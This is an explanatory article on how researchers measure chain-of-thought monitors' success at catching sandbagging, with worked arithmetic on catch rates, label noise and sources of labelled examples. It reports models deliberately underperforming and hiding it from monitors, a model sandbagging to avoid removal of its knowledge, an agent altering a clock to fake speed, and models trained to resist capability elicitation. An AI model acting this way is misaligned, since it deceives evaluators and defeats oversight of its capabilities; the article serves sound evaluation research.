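# Measuring how well chain-of-thought monitors catch sandbagging

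## Sandbagging, the monitors that look for it, and the four possible outcomes

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI model on a test of its capabilities. A model is sandbagging if it knows the answer to a virology question and gives a wrong one on purpose, but not if it gives the same wrong answer out of ignorance. Researchers can try to tell the difference by having a second model, called a chain-of-thought monitor, read what the first one wrote as it worked, including its step-by-step reasoning, and judge whether the attempt was genuine. They can measure how often the monitor catches sandbagging and how often it raises a false alarm, though both figures depend heavily on how they set up the test.

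Sandbagging is a concern because developers and governments rely on dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have written safety plans in which the results of these tests trigger stricter precautions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a model that conceals its abilities could therefore be deployed with fewer safeguards than it needs, and without its users understanding the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds that a flawed assessment can distort governance decisions and forecasts of risk.

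According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, a model that recognises a test may underperform because a strong result in biosynthesis or cyberoffence could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. Hidden underperformance can also arise without the model making any such calculation. Taylor and colleagues mention a botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which leaves the knowledge in place but hidden, and a malicious developer who trains a model to fail the tests.

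Some authors also use "sandbagging" for a second situation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability from one that withholds effort on safety work, such as a security review. A human reviewer or a weaker model usually has to judge safety work without an answer key. Most capability tests have one, so the evaluator knows that an answer was wrong, if not why.

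### From transcript to verdict

A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. On a multiple-choice question it may be a paragraph that weighs the options before the model names one. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use other tools, may write a few lines of reasoning before each command. The trace is one part of the transcript, which AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes as a detailed record of everything a model did during a task. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.)

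The trace is of interest because sandbagging involves a decision to fail, and a model may write that decision down. But Li and Siegel (2025), in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, found that models did not always state their intention in the trace, even when nobody had told them a monitor would read it.

A monitor is a model prompted to read another model's output and score how suspicious it is. In most of this research, it is an ordinary general-purpose model with a page of instructions. Li and Siegel, for example, gave multiple-choice questions to ten models and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their main monitor. For each question, the monitor received the question and the model's entire response, including its reasoning. Its instructions were to look for explicit statements that the answer would be false, signs of censoring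 or manipulating the answer, and reasoning or errors that seemed suspicious. It then listed the features of the response that pointed to a genuine attempt and those that pointed to deliberate underperformance. Finally, it returned a score from 1 (most likely sabotage) to 100 (most likely genuine), or a separate label if the model had refused to answer.

The researchers reached a verdict by comparing that score with a threshold they chose, the score at which a run counts as flagged. Li and Siegel set theirs at 70, and responses that scored lower failed. A different threshold can reverse the verdict on the same score.

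Long agent runs need more preparation. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, split its transcripts into chunks and repeated the first five messages in each, so that the monitor always had the task description. It asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. A 0 means that the monitor found nothing wrong, so low scores mean the opposite of what they mean in Li and Siegel's work. Such scores should not be read as probabilities, because METR found that its monitors were often poorly calibrated and rarely used the middle of the scale.

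### The four outcomes

Suppose evaluators have 100 runs and already know which are sandbagged. The rest are benign, meaning the model tried its best. The monitor flags some runs and passes the others, so each run falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are invented.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged run | 15 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 20 |
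| Benign run | 4 (false alarm) | 76 (correctly passed) | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of sandbagged runs that the monitor flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Many papers call it the true-positive rate or recall. The miss rate is the share of sandbagged runs that the monitor doesn't flag (5 of 20, or 25%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that the monitor flags (4 of 80, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are sandbagged (15 of 19, or about 79%).

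Readers can easily confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign runs that get flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the monitor flags only 5% of benign runs, yet 4 of its 19 flags, about 21%, are false alarms. The second figure also depends on how many sandbagged runs the evaluators included. When sandbagging is rare, precision (the share of flags that are correct) drops even if the monitor works exactly as before.

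A catch rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. A monitor that flagged all 100 runs would have a catch rate of 100% and would be useless. Overall accuracy is not much better as a summary. The monitor in the table gets 91 runs right, but one that never flagged anything would get 80 right without catching a single case. Taylor and colleagues build the same balance into their definition of detection, which requires avoiding both missed sandbaggers and false accusations of benign models. (They count whole models where the table counts runs, but the arithmetic is the same.)

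### Deliberate and honest error

To fill in such a table, someone has to know which row each run belongs to. A wrong answer alone doesn't show this, because a model can choose the same wrong option from ignorance or on purpose. Its explanation may help, but models also write confident, muddled explanations when they are trying their best.

Li and Siegel's monitor had this problem with both honest and sandbagged responses. It gave scores of only 20 to 40 to 13 responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smallest model in the study, produced while answering to the best of its ability. The monitor objected to basic errors, such as a mistake in a simple conversion, and to answers that did not match the reasoning. In some sandbagged responses, it noticed an inconsistency but attributed it to a genuine mistake. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models make more honest mistakes on harder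 tasks and that monitors sometimes cannot tell these from intentional ones, which raises the false-positive rate. Hard tasks are also where evaluators most want to know whether a failure was real.

Agent runs can also be ambiguous. In one of METR's examples, an agent reported that it could not reach the required accuracy and stopped, although it had used only about half of its token budget (the amount of text it could process) and other models and humans had shown that the task was doable. The agent may have been sandbagging, or it may have been bad at judging when to keep going. METR cautions that such behaviour is not necessarily evidence of sandbagging.

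Underperformance is hard to measure because it is the gap between what a model scored and what it could have scored, and the evaluator usually observes only the score. Researchers can measure both when they create the gap themselves. Taylor and colleagues worked with models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, the increase was statistically significant, and the password contained no help with the task. Without this check, a model that had lost the ability would have looked the same as a sandbagger. Evaluators can't run this check on a model whose sandbagging nobody planned, because they have no password for it.

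Taylor and colleagues tried to recover models' true scores by training them further on the test. This restored the full performance of their sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Another approach looks for patterns across many answers instead of reading the trace. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from clinical neuropsychology for recognising patients who feign impairment. On a forced-choice test, someone who does not know the answers will score at about chance. A score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

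Li and Siegel told ten models to fail four-option questions on hazardous knowledge, where guessing would yield 25%. When the prompt didn't mention a monitor, eight of the ten scored between 12% and 18%, after scoring 60% to 80% in earnest. When Li and Siegel also told the models to hide the sandbagging from a monitor, seven of the ten scored between 36% and 52%, which an honest but weaker model could easily have scored. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* responded to a prompt to underperform by favouring certain answer positions, rather than by avoiding the right answer. A score below chance is therefore good evidence of sandbagging, but a score above chance doesn't rule it out. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that also relies on behaviour alone, using a sequence of scores to separate sandbagging from incompetence.

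Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, causes the opposite error to sandbagging. As AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains, the model may seem to have a capability that it lacks. Reward hacking also tends to leave evidence. In one METR run, an agent asked to make a program faster altered the clock so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of its real time. The change was visible in the submitted code, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, missed it and gave a score of 0. A reviewer can still confirm this kind of cheating by checking the code, but often can't tell from a wrong answer whether a model was sandbagging. METR suspects that many sandbagging behaviours never show up in a model's output at all.

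### Capability, tendency and detection

People who ask whether sandbagging is a problem may want to know whether models can sandbag without anyone noticing, whether they tend to do so, or whether a given monitor would detect it if they did. The answers come from different experiments, and one can be reassuring while another is worrying.

Capability is the easiest to study, because researchers can instruct a model to sandbag. When Li and Siegel did this, some of the attempts got past their monitor. AISI also confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when induced to, even openly available models several generations behind the most advanced. If a model cannot sandbag unnoticed even under strong instructions, an auditor can argue that the risk is low. Finding that a model can is less informative, and Li and Siegel state that their results do not show how likely models are to sandbag of their own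 accord.

To measure tendency, researchers have to examine runs in which nobody asked for sandbagging. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model that reasoned in its trace about an intent to underperform. METR searched its own runs and found no clear natural cases either. Developers make similar checks. Anthropic's system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on potential sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes part of the method, in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. According to thezvi, Anthropic assumes that a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever putting its intention into words, though it might not do so every time. thezvi doubts that this will stay true and expects it to fail when the stakes are highest.

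A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens tests of tendency. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for honeypots, which are tests that offer a model an opportunity to misbehave. Misbehaving in a honeypot is evidence against a model, but declining to misbehave does not show that the model is safe. According to the news site Transformer, mentions of being tested appeared far more often in the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor's, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests much less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

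A catch rate measures detection, and the evidence on tendency depends on detection because a search that finds nothing is only as good as the monitor used. AISI acknowledges that the models in its 2,700 transcripts may have been sandbagging in ways that its monitors cannot detect. Suppose that AISI had used the invented monitor from the table, which misses a quarter of sandbagged runs, and that ten of the transcripts were sandbagged. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be below one in a million, and a clean result would be strong evidence against sandbagging on that scale. But if the model never mentions its intention in the trace, the misses are not independent, and the monitor may pass all ten for the same reason. The 75% catch rate would still be correct for the runs in the table, but it would be a poor guide to the monitor's chance of catching these ten.

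## How one catch rate is calculated, step by step

Li and Siegel published their sandbagging study with Mary Phuong in December 2025. Its headline figure is a miss rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the catch rate. Both percentages depend on which questions they chose, what they counted as successful sandbagging, how they labeled individual responses and which denominator they used.

### The questions and the three conditions

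Li and Siegel gave ten models two sets of 400 multiple-choice questions. The target set came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the control set came from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. A model that sandbags selectively should do badly on the target questions and about as well as usual on the control questions.

In the baseline condition, the models just answered the questions. In the monitor-unaware condition, the prompt told them to underperform on the hazardous material but didn't mention a monitor. In the monitor-aware condition, the prompt also told them that a monitor would read their entire output and asked them to hide the sandbagging from it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, notes that this prompt did not reveal what the monitor would check. GPT-4.1-mini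 then scored each response, with a cut-off of 70 out of 100.

### The sandbagging success score

Before asking whether the monitor caught the sandbagging, Li and Siegel had to establish that the models had done any. For this they used a success score, S, which needs only the answer key. It starts from the normalised accuracy loss, which is the drop in accuracy as a share of baseline accuracy:

loss = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when told to sandbag) ÷ baseline accuracy

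S = loss on target questions − loss on control questions

Suppose a model gets 70% of the WMDP questions right at baseline and 14% when told to sandbag. Its loss is 56 ÷ 70, or 0.80. On MMLU it slips from 80% to 76%, a loss of 4 ÷ 80, or 0.05. Its success score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. (These accuracies are invented, but the WMDP figures are typical of the models in the study.)

Subtracting the control loss guards against mistaking general confusion for sandbagging. If an odd prompt made a model lose 80% of its accuracy on both sets, S would be zero. Dividing by baseline accuracy makes strong and weak models easier to compare, since a 30-point drop is proportionally larger for a model that started at 40% than for one that started at 80%.

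For most models, S fell in the monitor-aware condition. If the model above scored 44% on WMDP instead of 14%, with the same MMLU result, its S would fall from 0.75 to about 0.32. Li and Siegel suggest that the two goals, failing the questions and hiding the failure, interfered with each other. This is compatible with Mahran's account, in which a model produces its trace and its answer in one computation, so changing the trace to conceal something can also change the answer.

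### Which responses count as sandbagged

S describes a whole set of questions, but the monitor judges one response at a time, so Li and Siegel needed to know which individual responses were sandbagged to calculate a miss rate. They counted a response as a sandbagging success if the model answered that question correctly at baseline and wrongly when told to sandbag. They used the correct baseline answer as a proxy for the model knowing the answer.

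The filter drops every question the model got wrong at baseline, because a second wrong answer would not be evidence of intent. It also drops questions the model answered correctly despite the instruction, even if the trace showed it trying to fail. This leaves only wrong answers to questions the model got right at baseline.

Bloom, Cooney and colleagues used much the same rule in *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*. They classified an example as sandbagging only when the model was right at baseline and wrong with the sandbagging prompt. They applied this rule to multiple-choice questions and later to 78 cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct succeeded on 46% of the challenges normally and 26% with the sandbagging prompt, and only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging under the rule. With so few, each transcript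 changes the catch rate by about six percentage points. Bloom and colleagues call the sample small and suggest repeating the experiment with more data and more models.

Haroen and colleagues added a further requirement when they measured whether a model would sandbag on data-analysis tasks. They too kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in a plain condition, but they counted a wrong answer as sandbagging only if a second model read the full transcript and classified the error as deliberate. This removes some honest mistakes. It would be a poor way to label data for testing a monitor, because it would exclude sandbagging that left no sign in the transcript and test the monitor only on cases that the second model had already caught. This problem matters less for Haroen and colleagues, who were measuring the model's behaviour rather than testing a monitor.

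*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also compares WMDP answers with and without an instruction to underperform, but its monitor measures how often the trace openly gives the instruction, or the reason behind it, as the justification for the answer. A monitor could have a higher catch rate than this by detecting other signs, such as an answer that contradicts the reasoning, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

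### The miss rate

With the successes labelled, the last step is a division:

miss rate = successes that the monitor approves ÷ all successes

Li and Siegel's monitor approved 2–6% of successes in the monitor-unaware condition and 16–36% in the monitor-aware condition. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives catch rates of 94–98% and 64–84%. Two of the ten models showed no significant rise in approval rate. Some models could therefore hide their sandbagging some of the time, but the monitor still caught most of their attempts.

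The number of successes limits how precise such a rate can be. If a monitor approves 40 of 160 successes, the miss rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 32%. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators report standard errors alongside their scores. Rates are less precise in the monitor-aware condition, where models sandbag less and so leave fewer successes to count. If one model's miss rate rises from 5% of 250 successes to 10% of 100, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, which most researchers would not call significant. The fact that two models showed no significant rise is therefore weak evidence that they could not hide their sandbagging.

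### Choosing the denominator

Li and Siegel's miss rate is the share of successful sandbagging attempts that the monitor approves, which is easy to mistake for the share of all questions. If a model answers 400 target questions in the monitor-aware condition and sandbags successfully on 160, and the monitor approves 40 of those, the miss rate is 40 ÷ 160, or 25%. But the model got away with sandbagging on only 40 of the 400 questions, or 10%.

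Both figures are correct. The 25% measures the monitor's performance, because it covers only the cases in which there was something to catch. The 10% measures the harm to the test, because the 40 approved responses lower the model's score by ten percentage points without raising suspicion. One could also divide the 40 approved responses by the number of questions the model answered correctly at baseline. If there were 300 of those, the model concealed its knowledge without detection on about 13% of them.

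The choice matters most when comparing conditions. Suppose that the same model, when unaware of the monitor, had produced 250 successes, of which the monitor approved 10. Its results would look like this:

| | Monitor-unaware | Monitor-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions | 400 | 400 |
| Sandbagging successes | 250 | 160 |
| Successes the monitor approved | 10 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 4% | 25% |
| Uncaught sandbagging, as a share of all questions | 2.5% | 10% |

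The miss rate rises by a factor of about six, but uncaught sandbagging rises only by a factor of four, because the model sandbagged less when it was also trying to hide it. With a steeper drop in sandbagging, the two measures could move in opposite directions. If the monitor-aware model had only 32 successes, 8 of them approved, the miss rate would still be 25%, but uncaught sandbagging would fall to 2% of all questions, less than in the monitor-unaware condition. An evaluator who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that awareness had made things worse, even though less sandbagging had gone undetected.

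Neither denominator gives the chance that the model as a whole goes undetected. In the monitor-aware column, the monitor flags 120 sandbagged responses. An evaluator who saw that many flags in one test would probably distrust the whole result, including the 40 responses that passed.

### Lucky guesses among the successes

A model can get a four-option question right at baseline by guessing, but the filter treats every correct baseline answer as one the model knew. If the model then guesses wrong in the sandbagging condition, the filter records an honest error as successful sandbagging. Li and Siegel acknowledge this source of noise in their labels.

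A worked example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 280 of 400 questions and guesses the other 120, with a one-in-four chance each time. At baseline it gets all 280 right and another 30 by luck. When told to sandbag, it deliberately spoils 80% of the answers it knows, which is 224. On the rest it guesses as before. Of the 30 questions that it got right by luck, it now gets three-quarters wrong, or about 22. The expected results are:

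| | Right when told to sandbag | Wrong when told to sandbag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 63.5 | 246.5 | 310 |
| Wrong at baseline | 22.5 | 67.5 | 90 |
| Total | 86 | 314 | 400 |

The filter finds about 246 successes, of which about 22 are honest errors. A perfect monitor would flag all 224 deliberate failures and approve the honest errors, but its published miss rate would still be about 9% because those approvals would count as misses.

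The size of this error depends on how many answers the model knows. A model that knew only 160 of the answers and guessed 240 would produce 45 honest errors among 173 successes, so a perfect monitor would appear to miss 26%. If the model knew 360, the figure would be about 2.5%. The filter therefore works worst on tests that are hard for the model, which include many of the tests that evaluators care about. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues explain that they needed a model that did reasonably well on the cybersecurity challenges because, when a model can barely do a task, a failure may just be noise.

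Similar rates of labelling error also occur in other kinds of data. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is a collection of agent transcripts. From a reviewed sample, METR estimated that 6% of the labels in one group were wrong.

The share of successes that are honest errors also depends on how much the model sandbags. If the model with 280 known answers spoiled only 40% of them, the filter would count about 134 successes, and the same 22 honest errors would be 17% of the total. This complicates the comparison between Li and Siegel's two conditions. Their models sandbagged less when monitor-aware, so honest errors would have made up a larger share of the successes, and the miss rate would have risen somewhat even if the models had hidden nothing.

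The published figures suggest that this accounts for only part of the rise. Suppose a model had 250 successes in the monitor-unaware condition and the monitor approved 10 of them (4%), all honest errors. If the number of successes halved in the monitor-aware condition, the same 10 errors would give a miss rate of 8%, but Li and Siegel's lowest monitor-aware rate is 16%. This argument assumes that the monitor treats honest errors the same way in both conditions, which may not be true. A monitor-unaware model might write that it intends to fail even on a question it cannot answer, and the monitor would flag that response.

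#### Whether models guess afresh

The 9% figure also depends on the model making a new guess each time. If it always gave the same answer to a question it did not know, a lucky correct guess at baseline would stay correct unless the model deliberately changed it, so these honest errors would disappear.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested how consistent models are by asking them each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 96% of questions in a version of MMLU, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 62%. The larger model was consistently wrong on 17% of questions, and wrong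 but inconsistent on only 2%.

The example therefore probably overstates the problem for a large model, but it may not for a small one. The smallest model in Li and Siegel's study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is close in size to the ones that Pinhanez and colleagues found inconsistent. However, Pinhanez and colleagues recorded the answer after only a few characters of output, so the models had no chance to reason first. Models that write out their reasoning may be more consistent or less.

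If a model gets a question right with probability p, whatever its instructions, the chance of a false success (right at baseline and wrong the next time) is p × (1 − p). For a pure guess among four options, this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The chance peaks at 25% for a question that the model gets right half the time, so partial knowledge can create more false successes than blind guessing.

#### Estimating the noise from the reversals

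Counting reversals is a way to check the noise without extra runs. Reversals, shown in the bottom-left cell of the table, are questions the model got wrong at baseline but right when told to sandbag. They are mostly luck, because a model that is trying to fail has no reason to improve. If the model guesses independently in both conditions, as many answers should change from wrong to right by chance as from right to wrong. In the example, both numbers are 22.5.

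This also explains why the problem affects S less than it affects the miss rate. The filter counts only losses, but S depends on the net change in accuracy, in which lucky gains and unlucky losses cancel out. In the example, the model's correct answers fall from 310 to 86, a drop of 224, which is the number it spoiled on purpose.

The same check can be applied to Bloom and colleagues' results. Their accuracies of 46% and 26% on 78 challenges correspond to about 36 and 20 successes, a net drop of 16. The filter found 17 sandbagged transcripts, which implies only one reversal. That suggests luck adds little noise, as expected when the answer is a string of text rather than one of four options. But this may underestimate the noise, because the prompt told the model to do everything badly, which would suppress lucky successes as well as earned ones.

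#### When label noise flatters a monitor

Besides making a good monitor look worse, honest errors can make a bad one look better, because only wrong answers pass the filter. A monitor that flagged every wrong answer, deliberate or honest, would have a miss rate of zero on this set. It would look better than the perfect monitor in the example, which would have a miss rate of 9%.

Bloom and colleagues noticed that their monitor could solve the easier questions itself and seemed to infer sandbagging from wrong answers. The catch rate alone cannot show whether a monitor is doing this or reading the trace for signs of intent. Evaluators can find out by measuring the false-positive rate on benign runs in which the model answered incorrectly, because a monitor that relies on wrong answers will flag many of those runs.

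### Repeating each question

The remedy that Li and Siegel propose is to run each question several times. A model that knows an answer should give it repeatedly, while a guesser should soon slip. If evaluators required the model to be right in every baseline run before a later wrong answer could count as sandbagging, the example would change as follows:

| Baseline runs, all of which must be right | Lucky guesses that qualify | Honest errors among the successes | Miss rate of a perfect monitor |
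|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22.5 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6% |

Three baseline runs remove most pure guesses but do much less about partial knowledge. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, the chance of a false success is 16% with one baseline run and still about 10% with three, because the model will often pass all three and can then make an honest mistake in the sandbagging condition.

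Stricter rules reduce this further. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes ten correct answers out of ten as a reasonable standard for saying that a model knows a subject. Pinhanez and colleagues consider that too strict for judging consistency and accept nine out of ten. In a sandbagging test, the stricter rule favours questions that the model finds easy, so the catch rate would describe how well the monitor detects sandbagging where a wrong answer is easiest to notice. Evaluators would know less about its performance on hard questions.

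Evaluators can also repeat the sandbagging condition and compare accuracy rates instead of single answers. Suppose a model gets a question right in nine of ten baseline runs and in two of ten runs when told to sandbag. About one of its eight wrong answers in the sandbagging runs would probably have occurred anyway. Comparing the rates gives a good estimate of how many responses were sandbagged but doesn't show which ones, so evaluators would have to correct the miss rate for the expected number of honest errors.

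Setting the temperature to zero could reduce the compute needed, since in theory the model would then give the same answer every time, but it could also alter the behaviour under study. Bloom and colleagues found that temperature can strongly affect how much a model sandbags. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce the variance of a score.

Repeated runs improve the labels more than they improve the precision of the overall score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from chance variation between runs. With N questions and R runs of each:

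variance of the score = (variance between questions + average run-to-run variance ÷ R) ÷ N

Adding runs per question reduces only the run-to-run part of the error, while adding questions also reduces the between-question part. For the example model at baseline, the standard error of its 77.5% score is about 2.1 percentage points with one run per question. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 1.7 points, because the 400 questions are a sample of all the questions the evaluators could have asked. If the evaluators care only about those 400 questions, the between-question part no longer counts as error, and more runs can make the score as precise as they like.

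An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between repeating the baseline run and testing more questions. Three baseline runs of 400 questions use as much of the budget as one run of 1,200. The larger set would narrow the confidence interval around the miss rate, but the interval would be centred on the wrong number because about 9% of the successes in the example would still be honest errors.

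## Where labelled examples of sandbagging come from

To measure a monitor's catch rate, researchers need runs they already know are sandbagged. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to sandbag, as Li and Siegel did. Researchers can also give a model a reason to sandbag, train it to underperform, or search old transcripts for sandbagging that nobody planned.

| Source of examples | How researchers confirm the label | Main concern |
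|---|---|---|
| Models instructed to sandbag | Compare answers with and without the instruction | The trace may state the plan more openly than a real sandbagger's would |
| Models given a motive | Compare answers with and without the motive | The model may not believe the story |
| Models trained to underperform | Supply a password that restores the full score | The model may fail without any reasoning about failing |
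| Natural cases found by search | Review each transcript | The search finds only sandbagging that leaves visible signs |

### Models instructed to sandbag

Instructing a model to sandbag takes little effort, and the same model can supply benign runs by answering the same questions without the instruction. The monitor must not see the instruction, because it could then sort the runs without reading the trace. Researchers still have to check each answer against the baseline.

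Even an answer that passes this check may not resemble real sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines the habit of favouring one answer position, which *Below-Chance Blindness* found in small models. A model that always chose option B would get about three-quarters of four-option questions wrong without considering their content. Many of those answers would count as sandbagged because the model had answered the same questions correctly at baseline, but the trace would contain no decision to avoid the right answer. Researchers can detect this habit by shuffling the options and checking whether the model's choice follows position or content.

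### Models given a motive

Researchers can instead describe a situation in which a high score would have bad consequences for the model. In *Ablations for “Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming”*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sandbagged on multiplication when a high score would have triggered the removal of its mathematical knowledge, even without an explicit goal in its prompt. Its trace indicated that it was trying to avoid the removal so that it could be deployed where it would be most helpful. The researchers found the same behaviour with questions on physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the arithmetic test.

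Such a trace is probably closer to real sandbagging than one that repeats an order, because the model has to get from a consequence to a decision by itself. However, not every model responds to the motive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two models, Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, on questions with and without a warning that advanced knowledge would lead to the model's deletion. The researchers sampled 30 responses in each condition and checked whether the answers were correct. A monitor detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy, but GLM-5.3-Flash sandbagged too rarely for the researchers to score the monitor on it. This method measures catch rates only for models that sandbag in response to the motive used, so we don't know how well a monitor would catch GLM-5.3-Flash if it did sandbag.

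Some prompts combine a motive with an instruction. The prompt in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* threatens the model with deletion, permits incorrect answers and identifies one of the wrong options. A model that doesn't know the right answer can therefore choose a wrong one on purpose without concealing any knowledge, so researchers still need a baseline to show that it underperformed.

#### Making the model believe the story

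Haroen and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a model believes the motive it is given for sandbagging. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ordinary data-analysis questions with a note claiming that they came from a dangerous-capability test. They also told the model in the prompt that its developers would modify it if it scored high on such a test, so it should covertly underperform. Kimi still had to judge whether the note was credible.

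At first, Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions. In half of the runs it expressed doubt about the note in its trace, and in nearly all of those it answered honestly. Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that described the test as real. To check that the training had worked, they asked Kimi open questions about the invented test, and the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 100%. The sandbagging rate rose from 43% to 96%. Without the note, Kimi never sandbagged, before or after the training.

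This method checks what the model believes in addition to the usual check on its answers, but the training can damage the evidence a monitor needs. In experiments on several kinds of misbehaviour, Haroen and colleagues found that the standard version of this training often shortened or removed the trace. Scores on capability tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The researchers prevented it with an additional training step that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Anyone who uses similar models to test a monitor should compare the traces before and after training, because a low catch rate might reflect damaged traces rather than a weak monitor.

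#### Wrong answers that the prompt did not cause

Whether a prompt contains an order or a motive, some of the wrong answers that follow would have occurred anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculated how much uncertainty this adds to a catch rate. Let p₀ be the share of wrong answers without the prompt, p₁ the share with it, and T the share of wrong answers in the prompted runs that the monitor flags. If p₁ is greater than p₀, the prompt caused at least this share of the wrong answers in the prompted runs:

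R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

The catch rate on the answers that the prompt caused then lies between these limits:

lower limit = (T + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if that is negative

upper limit = T ÷ R, or one if that is greater than one

Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 20% of plain runs and 80% of prompted runs, and the monitor flags 70% of the wrong answers in the prompted runs. R is 0.75, so the catch rate on answers that the prompt caused is between 60% and 93%. The upper limit assumes that as many flags as possible fell on those answers, and the lower limit assumes that they fell first on answers that would have been wrong anyway. Running the question more often gives better estimates of p₀, p₁ and T but doesn't close the gap between the limits, which meet only if the model never gets the question wrong without the prompt.

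Whether a score uses the upper or lower limit can reverse a comparison. Fu and colleagues trained models to write traces that were easier to monitor. On one set of logic questions, which tested a behaviour other than sandbagging, the training raised a score based on the upper limit by about 12 points but lowered a score based on the lower limit by about 6.

### Models trained to underperform

In password-locked models like those Taylor and colleagues used, the password confirms hidden ability only for the test as a whole. A locked model also makes unintentional mistakes, so the password does not show that any particular wrong answer was deliberate. A test that judges single runs must still compare them with unlocked runs.

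The larger problem for chain-of-thought monitors is that training can make a model underperform without needing to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues say that, for this reason, their method makes it impossible to detect the sandbagging from the chain of thought, and that their models may have no concept of themselves as sandbagging. They chose the method because future systems may not need written reasoning to decide when to sandbag, though they think this assumption is probably too pessimistic for current systems. A monitor's low catch rate on such models would therefore be a poor estimate of how well it catches a model that has to plan its sandbagging in writing.

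Benign labels also need to be confirmed. Taylor and colleagues left one task out of the game for two of their benign models because further training had lowered the models' scores by about ten percentage points, and they could not easily rule out hidden underperformance.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares several ways of creating sandbagging in the same models. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a behaviour so that they can test detection against a known truth.) The researchers started with three small open models and induced underperformance in each in four ways:

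- a prompt to answer badly
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, with a password
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the desired behaviour
- a password lock followed by training that changes the model's internal processing when the password is missing

The study applied each of the three training methods five times to each of three models. Adding one prompted version of each model gives 48 model organisms. Each answered in an honest condition and a locked condition. Because the underlying models stay the same, a monitor test with this design could show whether the catch rate depends on how the sandbagging arose.

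Researchers can also confirm hidden ability by restoring it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in AI research and biosecurity, while performing normally on other tasks. A little further training on examples of honest work restored the suppressed abilities, which suggests that the models had not lost them. This is weaker evidence than unlocking a model with a password, since further training can also teach a model something new. Monitors that read only the models' output detected these models, so some trained sandbagging is visible in a transcript.

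### Natural cases found by search

Natural cases avoid artificial prompts and training, but someone has to find and classify them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a procedure for doing this for misbehaviour in general. The researchers turned an informal description of each behaviour into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. They tried it on 100 randomly chosen runs, revised it after checking the cases marked as severe, and compared its results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. A second model then checked the severe cases sceptically.

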